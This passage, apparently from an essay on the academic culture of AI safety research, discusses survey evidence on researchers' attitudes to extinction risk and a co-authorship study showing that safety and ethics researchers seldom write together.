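David Krueger's testimony about the old taboo and Dan Hendrycks's remark about a "coming-out" suggest that people felt freer to speak from 2023 on. But Krueger and Hendrycks were both campaigning on the subject, and neither was a doctoral student at the time.

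Surveys give some indirect evidence. Only 17% of Field's respondents agreed that safety work often slows progress and wastes time, so a student who proposed such work would probably not have faced general hostility. But grand forecasts could draw hostility. One respondent compared the reasoning in the assigned reading to the futurist Ray Kurzweil's and called it "bullshit thinking". In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 55% of those asked thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

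A student working on deception in language models could therefore expect a better reception than one writing about extinction directly. This fits what happened to Richard Ngo and his coauthors, whose paper got into ICLR after a chair at an earlier venue reportedly called it too speculative. None of these surveys shows whether students had asked to work on extinction risk and been refused, or whether Hinton and Bengio had made supervisors more willing to agree.

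The two men could plausibly have made AI researchers more willing to consider the risk. In 2022, the researcher Vael Gates interviewed about 100 AI experts about it. Field reports that these experts preferred technical material by machine-learning researchers to more philosophical writing. After 2023, a student could give a doubtful supervisor an essay by Bengio instead of a post from LessWrong.

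Senior scientists have also begun endorsing other people's warnings. In September, Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that leading figures had backed Paul Christiano, who saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Christiano has worked on alignment for a decade, but most of the field ignored the blogs and forums where much of his early work appeared.

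### Two communities that seldom write together

A student whose department thought AI safety was a strange topic could also find colleagues and money outside the university. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the field's culture in 2023 and called it an "epistemic community", a group that shares beliefs about what matters and how to study it. According to Silva and Oduro's summary, its members share a concern about catastrophic risk, use similar methods and have overlapping funders, and the community developed mainly outside universities with its own vocabulary. But work written for that community could be hard for outsiders to follow.

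Roytburg and Miller measured one result of this separation in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 papers on safety or ethics at 12 conferences from 2020 to 2025, and then mapped who had written papers with whom. They kept only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. Of the collaborations, 83.1% were between two safety researchers or two ethics researchers. For each one that crossed the divide, there were about 2.8 within safety and 2.1 within ethics:

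(2.8 + 2.1) / (2.8 + 2.1 + 1) ≈ 83%

If the authors labelled purely safety or purely ethics had chosen partners at random, about 51% of collaborations would have been within a group. The few links between the groups depended on a small number of people. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations within a group rose to 90.7%.

The division is probably less sharp than this suggests. About half of the 4,564 authors had used keywords from both fields, and the published percentages are consistent with each other only if the calculation excluded these authors or assigned each to one field. Excluding them would remove many of the people most likely to connect the two groups. Safety here also includes robustness, so many of the "safety" authors may have had no interest in extinction.

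Hinton's remark about discrimination and the replies to it can't have created this divide, since the data begin in 2020. The exchange may have deepened it, but Roytburg and Miller combine all six years in one network, so their results can't be used to compare collaboration before and after 2023.
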